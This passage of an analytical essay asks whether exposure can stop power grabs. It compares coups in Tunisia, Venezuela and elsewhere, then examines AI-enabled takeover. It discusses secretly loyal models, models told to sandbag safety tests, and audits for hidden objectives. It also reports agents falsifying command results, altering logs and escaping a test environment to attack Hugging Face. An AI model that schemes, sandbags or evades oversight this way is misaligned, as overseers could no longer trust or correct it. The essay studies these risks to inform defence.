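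Foreign investigators continued their work. In July 2016 the US Justice Department sued to recover more than $1 billion in assets and alleged that people connected with 1MDB had stolen over $3.5 billion. Its filings referred to a "Malaysian Official 1" whose description fit only Najib. Singapore closed the local branches of two banks involved. Najib stayed in office because his party, which had governed since independence in 1957, still supported him.

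Najib then tried to make himself harder to defeat. His coalition had kept its majority in 2013 with only 47% of the vote, thanks to favourable constituency boundaries, and in March 2018 parliament redrew the boundaries in the coalition's favour again. In April it made spreading "fake news" a crime. But in the election on 9 May the coalition's share of the vote fell to about 34%, and it won only 79 of the 222 seats. Najib accepted the result the next day. Within three days of the election the new government barred him from leaving the country, and he went to prison in 2022.

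Exposure helped to defeat Najib, but it isn't clear how much. Polls before the election suggested that voters worried more about the cost of living than about the scandal, which many blamed on a sales tax he had introduced in 2015. The opposition also had an unusually credible leader in Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister from Najib's own party who had turned against him over 1MDB. Mahathir could reassure voters who had never supported the opposition.

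Najib kept power for 34 months after the disclosure. He lost it because Malaysia still had an election in which officials counted the votes and soldiers accepted the result. A secret ballot also makes resistance much easier, because a Malaysian could vote against him without having to guess whether her neighbours would do the same, and she risked very little if they did not. Turkish voters had the same opportunity in 2014 and chose to keep Erdoğan.

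### Tunisia, 2021

Tunisia had advance warning of its self-coup. In May 2021 the news site Middle East Eye published a leaked memo, addressed to President Kais Saied's chief of staff, that proposed a "constitutional dictatorship". It suggested that Saied invoke the constitution's emergency clause, Article 80, and use the army to enforce his decisions. Saied did not deny that his office had received the memo, but said he was not responsible for other people's advice.

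On 25 July he invoked Article 80, suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister. Soldiers blocked the gates of parliament and turned away its speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, that night. Crowds came out to celebrate. Parliament was deeply unpopular after years of economic trouble and a badly handled pandemic, and few Tunisians wanted to risk their safety to bring it back. This fits the model by Boleslavsky and colleagues, in which exposing a coup helps most when people value the government it would remove.

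Article 80 of Tunisia's constitution required parliament to remain in session throughout an emergency. The Constitutional Court should have enforced this, but it did not exist because politicians had argued for years over whom to appoint to it. Although lawyers could explain on television why Saied was wrong, no judge could issue a ruling that soldiers had to accept.

The army's obedience surprised many people, since in 2011 it had helped Tunisia become a democracy. Sharan Grewal's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (2024) offers two explanations. The first is that earlier rulers had neglected the army, so even modest favours mattered a lot. Saied put it in charge of the pandemic response, made a military doctor health minister and promoted senior officers to ranks they had rarely held. *Coup in Tunisia* (2022) similarly suggests that the generals wanted a strong leader who would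 protect the influence and resources they had gained over the previous decade. The second is that many soldiers agreed with Saied, as Grewal told Zachary White of POMED, an American group that studies democracy in the Middle East.

Grewal's other explanation is professionalism, because an army that has stayed out of politics may regard disobeying the president as a political act. One Tunisian general told him, "To say 'no, this is unconstitutional' would have been intervention into the political arena." In *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups*, Grewal argues that politicised armies make self-coups harder because the president has to win over one more group with its own interests. Brazil's commanders fit this description. The American case complicates the argument, since Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe a professional army that refused to help Donald Trump stay in office after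 he lost the 2020 election. But courts had already ruled against him dozens of times, and Congress had a fixed date to certify the winner. Tunisian officers had no court to tell them what the law required, whereas American officers could know this and still stay out of politics.

Foreign governments did little to penalize Saied. The United States cut its military aid gradually and only by half, which Grewal thinks was too little to change anyone's mind. In 2023 the European Union offered Saied more money, largely in return for help with migration. Goldsmith finds that self-coups are generally less likely to lead to competitive elections in countries that receive more economic aid, though this could partly reflect which countries receive it.

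In March 2022, members of Tunisia's suspended parliament met online, and 116 of the 217 voted to cancel President Saied's emergency measures. Saied dissolved parliament the same day, and the authorities opened an investigation into those who had taken part. He had been ruling by decree for months, and it was clear that the army would not act against him. When parliament held a similar vote in Seoul in 2024, soldiers and officials accepted it within hours. Saied later wrote a new constitution and won a second term in 2024, after the authorities had jailed or excluded most of his serious rivals.

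### Venezuela, 2024 to 2026

Venezuela's opposition produced better evidence than anyone in Turkey or Malaysia. Each voting machine in the presidential election of 28 July 2024 printed a tally sheet, and party witnesses had a right to a copy. Volunteers collected and scanned sheets from more than 80% of the machines, and the opposition put them online within days. The sheets showed Edmundo González with about 67% of the vote and President Nicolás Maduro with about 30%. The electoral council declared that Maduro had won with 52%, but never published results by polling station to support this.

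Voters could check the evidence themselves by looking up their own polling station and comparing its sheet with what they and their neighbours had seen there. This came close to making the result common knowledge, which few leaks do. Large protests broke out the day after the vote, even in poor districts that had long supported the government. About two dozen people died, and the security forces arrested about 2,000. The protests faded within days, and in September González fled to Spain.

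Maduro had lost the voters, but he could keep power without them if the electoral council declared him the winner, the Supreme Court confirmed the result and the army stayed loyal. bne IntelliNews' *Trump says US will run Venezuela after Maduro capture* reports that he kept the support of the council and the army and began another six-year term in January 2025. His generals had good reasons to stay loyal. Many had profitable interests in state businesses, and several faced American criminal charges that a new government might not have protected them from.

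All three leaders in Zhu's figures who refused to accept election results failed, but Maduro never had to reject an official result, because his own officials announced it. Trump, one of the three, was rejecting a defeat that election officials had confirmed. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia also rejected an official defeat when he refused to leave after losing in 2016, and West African troops eventually forced him out.

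Maduro lost power on 3 January 2026, more than 17 months after the election, when American forces attacked Caracas and captured him. Two days later he told a Manhattan court that he was "still president", according to ABC News' *Maduro declares 'I am innocent' and 'still president' in Manhattan court appearance* (2026).

The tally sheets probably had little to do with Maduro's capture. The United States had already stopped recognising him as president in 2019 and charged him with drug trafficking in 2020. The sheets did weaken his position abroad, since many governments refused to recognise his new term, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* notes. This may have left him with fewer defenders. But if the United States had acted to enforce the election result, it would presumably have put González in office. The opposition leader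 María Corina Machado asked for that on the day of the capture. President Trump instead said that the United States would run the country for the time being, and praised Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, for being willing to cooperate, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Rodríguez took over, and Reuters' *Maduro is out but his top allies still hold power in Venezuela* (2026) described her as part of the small group that had already run the government. La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) reported that she promised elections in October, after Machado's return to the country had increased the pressure for them. A fourth round of talks between the two sides ended on 23 November without an election date (Silva, *Venezuela Talks Still Lack an Election Date*, 2026). A foreign army removed Maduro from power,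 but his allies kept most of what they had taken with him.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these four cases with the four from the United States, Peru, South Korea and Brazil. "Time available" is roughly how long opponents had before the wrongdoers could block them or get what they wanted.

| Case | Enforcer's independence | Control of armed force | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
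| United States, 1972–74 | High: courts and Congress | Army stayed out | About two years | Nixon resigned |
| Peru, 2000 | Low until Congress members deserted | Allied generals would not fight | Weeks | Fujimori fell |
| South Korea, 2024 | High: National Assembly | Commanders loyal, troops reluctant | An hour or two | Martial law ended overnight |
| Brazil, 2022 | High: electoral court | Army and air force refused | Two months | Plot failed before exposure |
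| Turkey, 2013–14 | Low: government moved police and prosecutors | Police obeyed government | Days | Erdoğan stayed |
| Malaysia, 2015–18 | Low for prosecutors, higher for elections | Not used against voters | 34 months | Najib stayed until he lost an election |
| Tunisia, 2021 | Low: no constitutional court | Army obeyed Saied | Hours | Saied stayed |
| Venezuela, 2024–26 | Low: council and courts loyal | Army loyal | Days | Maduro stayed until US forces captured him |

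These cases do not show that exposure works about half the time. They are well known and have clear outcomes, and in Brazil exposure did not cause the failure. A fair estimate would start from a list of disclosures and track what happened after each one, including the many that led to nothing and that people have forgotten.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Venezuela shows that strong, checkable evidence does not always bring a ruler down, even when most voters have already turned against him. Malaysia shows that a leader who controls the prosecutors isn't necessarily safe, and Peru shows that an army full of a leader's allies may not fight for him.

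Eight cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Saied and Maduro each had an obedient army and faced no independent court, so either factor could explain their success. Malaysia helps a little, because Najib controlled the prosecutors but not the outcome of the vote, and he eventually lost the election. But Malaysia differs from Venezuela in many other ways, including its wealth and how much its leaders had to fear from leaving office.

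The first column also relies on hindsight. South Korea's National Assembly looks like a strong enforcer because it managed to vote. If soldiers had cleared the chamber in time, it would have had the same constitutional powers but might now look as weak as Tunisia's parliament. Someone judging a live case has to estimate an enforcer's strength before it is tested.

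## What an AI-backed power grab would still need from other people

Nicolás Maduro could stay in power without the voters' support as long as he had the army and a few officials. AI could further reduce the number of people a plotter needs, perhaps one day to zero, but in late 2026 a plotter would still need many. The table lists the main kinds of help they would have to provide. The times are rough estimates of how long people would take to withdraw that help once they had agreed to do so.

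| What the plotters need | Who could withhold it | How fast | What AI would have to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | The AI company's staff | Hours | Direct its own research and keep its own systems running |
| Chips | Designers, factories and their governments | Days to stop deliveries, years to wear out existing chips | Design and make chips |
| Data centres and electricity | Landlords, technicians, grid operators | Minutes to days | Run, repair and guard the sites and their power supply |
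| Money | Investors, lenders, customers | Days for new money, months for existing contracts | Earn or steal enough to pay the bills |
| Government permission | Ministers, regulators, courts | Hours to months | Deceive officials, or make their orders unenforceable |
| Force and administration | Soldiers, police, civil servants | Hours | Fight, police and govern |
| Restraint by outsiders | Rival companies, foreign states | Days to months | Defeat or deter them |

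### How many refusals it takes

Suppose an organization, such as a tax office, has a staff of 1,000 and needs 800 of them to function. If 30% of the staff refuse to work after the power grab is exposed, 700 remain and the office can't function. If AI can do the work of 150 people, the office has the equivalent of 850 and keeps running.

More generally, the function fails if the share who refuse is greater than (1,000 + A − 800) ÷ 1,000, where A is the number of people whose work AI can do. The threshold is 20% without AI, 35% when A is 150, and 100% when A is 800. Once A reaches 800, no strike can stop the work.

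AI can deter a strike well before that. In the regime-change game, θ is the share of staff who must strike to stop the function. If surveillance makes people want a 70% chance of success before they strike, they do so only when θ is below 0.3. Without AI, θ is 0.2, so the staff strike and win. Once AI can do the work of just over 100 people, θ passes 0.3 and everyone stays at work, although fewer than a third of them could still halt the office. If a 40% chance were enough, AI would have to do the work of just over 400 people to prevent the strike.

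Real workers aren't interchangeable, which can help the strikers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are specialists, the function needs 15 of them, and AI can do none of their work. Then six specialists can stop the function by refusing to work, even if all 980 non-specialists keep working. A strike also succeeds if AI takes over the strikers' work too slowly, for example if it needs two weeks and the function can survive for only three days without them.

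Automation also creates a new dependence on whoever supplies the AI. Suppose the office has dismissed 350 people and relies on AI for the work of 150. The remaining 650 employees and the AI together do the work of 800 people, which is the minimum the office needs. If the supplier switches off the AI, the office fails even if every employee cooperates.

### Research staff

An AI company's researchers and engineers can stop work whenever they choose. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that these employees have more power than their chief executives, because so few people can do the work. An AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown by early 2025, but the investor still thought losing staff could be fatal to an AI company.

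AI now does much more of this work. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Google reported in the same month, October, that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One engineer may steer many AI agents at once, so this doesn't mean Google needed 88% of its engineers. A company that lost half its staff could probably still make its most urgent changes.

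By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, while insisting that humans would keep overseeing the process. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because AI can be a major factor in progress and still need people at many steps.

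*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That low rate is a problem for a plotter, who may not need a better model but does need to keep the current one running. Existing code would keep working for a while if the engineers walked out, so the damage might build up slowly.

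Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September people still set the company's research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), recent models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had devised but the models had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This was a single comparison, and another method might have given a very different figure.

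A plot that depends on building a much better model would probably stall if most of the researchers left, but one that can use an existing model needs far fewer people, mainly those who keep the model running.

Outsiders may struggle to tell how many that is. METR had unusually good access for an outside evaluator when it produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors, which is plausible. Even so, anyone trying to estimate A for an AI company has to rely heavily on what the company chooses to reveal.

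### OpenAI's employees and the board, November 2023

AI researchers have already shown that they can decide who runs their company. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the right to do so because a non-profit board then controlled the business, and no investor could outvote it. Their announcement gave little reason beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff no examples, and the next day another senior executive told employees that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance.

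By Monday more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and had earlier sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing him of persistent lying. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

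The staff coordinated well. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, so nobody risked unemployment, and each employee could see how many colleagues had already signed. They also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Brookings rightly treats the episode as proof of the employees' power, but they used that power on behalf of the person the board had accused.

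We can't tell what they would have done with better evidence. Helen Toner, one of the former directors, didn't explain the decision in detail until May 2024, when she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. The contents of Sutskever's memo emerged about two years after the dismissal, in testimony for a lawsuit. By then, an outside law firm had concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him.

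This episode shows that an accusation can fail badly when the accusers withhold their evidence and the accused is popular. The directors had legal authority over the company, but its staff would not work for them. Nobody had accused Altman of trying to seize power, so the episode didn't test how AI researchers would respond to a coup. But in a power grab, employees who trusted their chief executive might similarly threaten to leave unless the investigators backed down.

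### Chips, data centres and electricity

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Any of these companies, or its government, could stop deliveries within days.

But chips that have already arrived keep working. In 2024 Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory during 54 days of training a model on 16,384 chips. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, only about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate, and many faults are less serious. A plotter who already has enough chips could keep most of them running for years.

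The experience of Huawei, a Chinese technology company, shows how hard it is to replace chip manufacturers. In May 2020 the United States announced rules that would cut Huawei off from TSMC after 120 days, and Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. Despite strong government support, it did not release a phone with a comparably advanced Chinese-made chip until August 2023. An embargo could therefore cripple a plot that needs several more years of growth, but it would do little against one that is nearly ready.

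Data-centre landlords could act much faster, because they can disconnect a tenant in minutes if they are willing to break the contract or have grounds to end it. AI companies rent a lot of their computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, a higher figure probably because it includes more than leases.

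Cloud companies have cut customers off after public scandals. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon said it would stop hosting the social network Parler, and did so a little over a day later. Microsoft took longer. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's services seven weeks after the story appeared. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings by then.

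A leading AI company would find it much harder to move, because hardly anyone has enough spare chips to host it. It might avoid this problem by owning its data centres, as Google does. It would still need technicians to replace faulty parts and guards to keep the police out, at least until robots could do both jobs.

An AI-backed power grab would also need electricity. A large AI data centre can use a gigawatt, as much as a sizeable city, and a grid operator can cut the supply in minutes. Backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. Some companies now generate their own electricity from gas, but a pipeline operator can stop the gas. Grid and pipeline operators would probably wait for a lawful order before cutting anything off. That makes electricity a serious weakness for the head of a company but a much smaller one for a head of state, who may be able to order the operators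 to maintain the supply.

### Investors and customers

OpenAI shows how much some AI companies still depend on other people's money. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion. If exposure drove away half its customers' spending and costs stayed the same, the quarterly loss would rise to $15.9 billion. OpenAI had also put off a stock-market listing until 2027 and was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors who hadn't yet paid could quickly change their minds.

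Anthropic would be harder to deprive of money. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts its proceeds from the November share sales at about $117 billion after fees. Together, these come to nearly $250 billion, though the company's commitments are much larger. Shareholders who turned against it now could sell only to other investors, which would not take any money back from Anthropic. A collapse in the share price would hurt it mainly by making it harder to raise more money and by reducing the value of its employees' shares.

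Those shareholders also couldn't replace Anthropic's leaders. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that seven people, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, will hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share. The company also has a trust to protect its public mission, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule it if the employees agree. Elizabeth Holmes had a voting majority at Theranos too, but it didn't save the company, because Theranos kept needing new money. A company with a few years of cash could hold out much longer. But seven people are harder to corrupt than one, and a founder with secret plans would presumably have to persuade or deceive several of the others.

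Some suppliers have also become investors. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for it, and in November bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion in further financing it had offered. A supplier that cuts off a company it has invested in loses sales and damages its own investment, so it might give an accused company more time than an ordinary supplier would. But it would also be a deceived investor, and deceived investors tend to punish misconduct severely.

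Forethought suggests that very advanced AI could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. Most of that money would still come from customers and investors who could take it elsewhere. To avoid depending on them, plotters would have to steal the money, trade anonymously or control a government that collects taxes.

### Government permission

A government can stop a company quickly. In April 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from buying American components because it had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. Just over three weeks later ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened, and in July the government lifted the ban after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine. A similar order against an AI company could cover its chips, government contracts or right to operate.

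The ZTE case also shows that a president can restore permission that the government has taken away, and so does the TikTok ban. In 2024 Congress banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The law took effect two days later. The next day, Trump returned to office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and TikTok stayed available for the rest of the year. If the plotters include the president, or have his support, a regulator's refusal may do little to stop them.

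### Soldiers and officials

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German official, seized Berlin with several thousand troops, and the army's commanders refused to fire on them. He had all the force he needed, but senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of Berlin's power and water. He gave up on the fifth day.

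AI could now draft the decrees and do much of the paperwork that Kapp's officials refused to do, but it could not yet run the water supply alone. It might not have got him the money either, because the bankers were withholding their authorisation as well as their labour. An AI that can do a banker's work is of little use to a plotter unless the payment system accepts its instructions. The officials who control such systems are therefore harder to replace than those who only do the work, and will remain so until someone gives AI the authority to approve payments.

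AI is also some way from replacing soldiers. The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of how far armies have automated. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025 another brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only machines. But nearly all of these machines had remote human operators, who could have refused to take part, and after the July capture infantry moved in to hold the position.

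Even so, partial automation reduces the number of people a plotter has to win over. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Suppose a plotter needs a battalion of 600 soldiers to take the capital. If each operator can direct machines that do the work of ten soldiers, he needs only 60 loyal people, who are much easier to choose reliably than 600.

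Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar go further, arguing that AI could design weapons without human engineers who might reveal the plan, that a small group could build up a military force quickly and in secret, and that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. There is evidence that small drone forces can stay hidden. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. The preparations took about 18 months, and Russia's security services apparently did not notice them, even though the country was at war.

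Controlling a country takes far more than that attack, which destroyed aircraft but did not have to hold any territory. An American military manual from 2006 suggests at least 20 troops or police for every 1,000 residents when fighting an insurgency, or one million for a country of 50 million people. If each robot could do the work of four people because it never slept, the plotters would need 250,000 robots. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. Running all of them around the clock would cost about $39 billion a year at $18 an hour, or $2.2 billion at $1. A rich state could afford either, but nobody has robots that can do the job, and nobody could build 250,000 of them in secret. The calculation also assumes widespread armed resistance, and a regime that most people tolerated could manage with far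 fewer robots.

Factories and power stations take years to build and are visible from space, so a secret build-up seems plausible for a sudden attack but not for the long occupation that might have to follow. The argument about workers' strikes is stronger for offices than for water, railways and hospitals. The state also still has overwhelming force against the head of a company. A few police officers could arrest him the morning the story broke, unless he could already disable their communications or threaten something they valued.

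A head of state can automate his army in public, so he doesn't need to build up forces in secret. A new drone factory won't look suspicious if parliament has paid for it.

Forethought notes that after a coup, such a leader could replace even his closest human allies with AI systems. Dictators have often turned on their allies, but they always needed other people to take their place. A general who joins an AI-enabled coup therefore risks more than falling out of favour, because the new regime might not need generals at all.

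### Rival companies and foreign states

Rival AI companies can give a plotter's opponents systems of similar strength to search for hidden loyalties or defend military networks, though they can't switch off the plotter's own systems. They could do this within days of exposure if the government asked. How much it would help depends on how close their systems are to the plotter's in capability. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the results on one difficult science test, and expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects. Competition in released models still looks intense, since Google alone released four between 13 October and 18 November 2026. But a company may have a much better model that it has not released, and Forethought warns that the company's leaders could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly in tests. Rivals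 might then believe that they could defend the country when they could not.

Foreign states have more varied tools, but they use them slowly or with limited effect. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, but the war continued. South African police could escort Lesotho's prime minister home in 2014 because Lesotho is small and surrounded by South Africa. No government would send police to Washington or Beijing, or risk nuclear war to restore another country's constitution. Chips are probably the strongest leverage outsiders have against a power grab in the United States, because the factories in Taiwan and the chipmaking machines from the Netherlands are beyond an American plotter's legal authority. This leverage would probably be weaker against China, which already makes many of its own chips,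 though worse ones.

Foreign states would have a stronger motive to intervene if they thought the winner could soon dominate them too. They might then try to sabotage data centres or demand access to the AI. Such threats could frighten officers into abandoning the plotters, or let the plotters present themselves as defenders of the nation.

### When a president and an AI company work together

The head of an AI company has no army and cannot raise taxes or overrule a regulator, while a president may not understand or control the AI. If the two work together, landlords, grid operators, investors and regulators lose most of their power to stop them. The plotters would still need engineers to run the systems, soldiers to direct the machines, and chips from abroad if they wanted to expand.

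The president and the AI company's leader would also need each other, though perhaps not for long. Once the president's own people could run the AI, he could arrest the company's leader. The company's leader could make the AI secretly loyal to himself and wait for the army to adopt it. Each would know that the other could betray him. Alberto Fujimori's alliance with Vladimiro Montesinos broke within days of the first video. A leak that showed one partner preparing to betray the other might do more damage than proof of the plot itself.

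## Whether exposure comes in time and is believed

A grid operator can cut off a data centre in minutes, but somebody has to convince it to do so first. If it takes R months to convince people and carry out a response, and the plot becomes impossible to stop in month N, the evidence has to come out before month N − R.

R changes as the plot advances. Early on, most of the people the plotters depend on are still in place, but there is little proof, and they may argue about it for a long time. Later the proof is better, but many of the people who could have acted on it have lost their jobs or their access. The table gives an invented example in which plotters try to fill an army with machines secretly loyal to them, and the plot passes the point of no return at the end of month 12.

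| Exposed at the end of | Evidence | Months to convince people | Months to act | Response complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | One engineer's suspicion | 12 | 1 | Month 14, too late |
| Month 6 | Training records | 3 | 1.5 | Month 10.5, in time |
| Month 10 | Machines openly disobeying | 0.5 | 3 | Month 13.5, too late |

Kim Min-seok's warning about martial law in South Korea and the leaked memo in Tunisia both resemble the case in the first row of the table. Each came months before the event, and neither prevented it. President Yoon's broadcast declaring martial law exposed the plan only as it was being carried out, but nobody could dispute what was happening, and the National Assembly could still meet.

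Early exposure can still help if it starts an inquiry that can obtain better evidence. The Watergate inquiries did this after the first newspaper stories had failed, but they took more than a year. AI could shorten a plot without shortening the time people need to respond. If the twelve months in the example shrank to three, and people still needed four and a half months to react, even exposure on the first day would come too late.

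Outsiders also can't be sure when N is. In an ordinary coup, troops in the streets warn everyone that time is short, but a plot that relies on secret loyalties may pass the point of no return without any visible sign.

### A plot that outruns suspicion

The most detailed account of such a plot is AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario that Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025. In August 2027, the CEO of the leading AI company secretly makes its next AI system loyal to himself. Later that year, the president puts the company under an oversight committee and takes away the CEO's special access. By then the CEO is already in an "essentially winning position", in Kastner's words, because the AI system under oversight is loyal to him.

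In one scenario, the government merges the rival American AI projects into one executive's project in early 2028. The rivals' leaders correctly suspect him and demand that their own AI systems audit his. The government agrees, but the auditors' systems are weaker and find nothing. Officials then blame the suspicions on envy, which is easy to believe because the rivals really are envious. Late in 2028 the army asks the executive's AI to help develop autonomous weapons. He ends up running the country from behind the presidency, without needing an open coup.

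"Essentially winning" overstates his position in August 2027. No army is using his AI yet, his rivals still have their own computers, and the president can take over the company's decisions within months. If someone had produced proof that autumn, officials could have seized the data centres, gone back to an older model and arrested him. But he has made it very likely that nobody will find the proof. Exposure could probably still have stopped him until the merger, and perhaps until the army adopted the AI.

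The AI Futures Project's team guessed that there is a 2% to 20% chance of an AI company's chief executive using AI to become dictator, assuming AI systems do not themselves take over. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 30% likely, that works out to 1.4% to 14% overall. The team thought the figure would be higher if it included small groups as well as lone executives. The tenfold range shows how little anyone knows about this, and the estimate doesn't separate plots that are exposed from those that never are.

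The scenario also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals a system has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its head wants to rule. Kastner acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, since a developer who can't check a system's goals can't easily know that he has instilled the right ones. According to the scenario, safety researchers at the leading companies are most likely to doubt the first assumption.

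One critic argued in an online reply that a secretly loyal AI might multiply its master's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most if it had to manipulate the news and his opponents too subtly for anyone to notice. An executive with a 1% chance would then have about 9%, and one with a 0.1% chance would have about 1%. More obvious manipulation would alert the people who were losing, and they would have good reason to look for the cause.

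The critic later accepted that an AI vastly better than any human at politics, which the scenario assumes, would probably succeed. Others replied that millions of copies working together might not need to be that capable. The objection still seems strong for AI that is only somewhat better than human politicians. A plotter with such an AI could stay hidden or change the outcome dramatically, but would find it hard to do both.

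### Proving a secret loyalty

Anyone in Peru could understand the video of Vladimiro Montesinos handing $15,000 to a congressman. An AI model's secret loyalty is harder to show the public, because it is a pattern somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up the model, and the model may behave perfectly until the power grab. An accuser has to show that the loyalty exists, and then who put it there.

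In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automated graders that score AI answers, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing this. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer does, and failed.

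Three days would be fast enough in most plots. But these teams knew there was something to find, and the company that had hidden it opened its files to them. An executive accused of treason would rather give his auditors only the limited access that the fourth team had.

Auditors are also starting to use AI. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an AI agent repeating the exercise found the objective in 13% of its investigations, or 42% when it pooled the results of many. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test made up of 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The AI investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model, so access to the internals may matter less than the first experiment suggested. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Models better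 trained not to confess were harder to catch, and a real plotter would presumably avoid the methods that are easiest to detect.

Even a good audit can leave people unsure. Suppose 1 in 100 AI systems has a secret loyalty, and an audit flags 80% of those systems but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of 10,000 systems, the audit would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 495, so a flagged system would have only a 14% chance of having a secret loyalty. If a second, independent audit of the same quality also flagged the system, the chance would rise to 72%, and a third would raise it to about 98%. Each extra audit takes time, and the second and third add much less evidence if they make the same mistakes as the first.

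Not every response requires 98% certainty, though. An army can postpone a delivery of robots for a month if it thinks the accusation is 14% likely to be true, since a month's delay does little harm compared with a coup. It would need to be much more certain before arresting the head of the company that made them. An accuser who asks for the arrest first may therefore get neither the arrest nor the delay.

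Investigators also need records they can trust, and AI systems can tamper with these. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which examines a hacking incident at OpenAI, reports that more than 7% of the transcripts showed false results for commands the AI agents had run. The falsifications investigators saw were crude tests and easy to notice. The agents also altered some logs, though not the ones the transcripts came from, and they seldom seemed to want to deceive people. A system built to protect its master would have a much stronger reason to deceive investigators.

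Even after finding that an AI was loyal to an executive, investigators would still have to establish whether he was behind it. Kastner points out that an executive using a loyal AI and an AI using a gullible executive would look the same from outside. The executive could say that the model had gone wrong by accident and that he was its first victim. His accusers would probably need conventional evidence, such as a witness or a written order, to refute him.

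### Response times after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and nobody was trying to seize power, but the incident shows how fast a company, outside investigators and governments responded once they learned of it.

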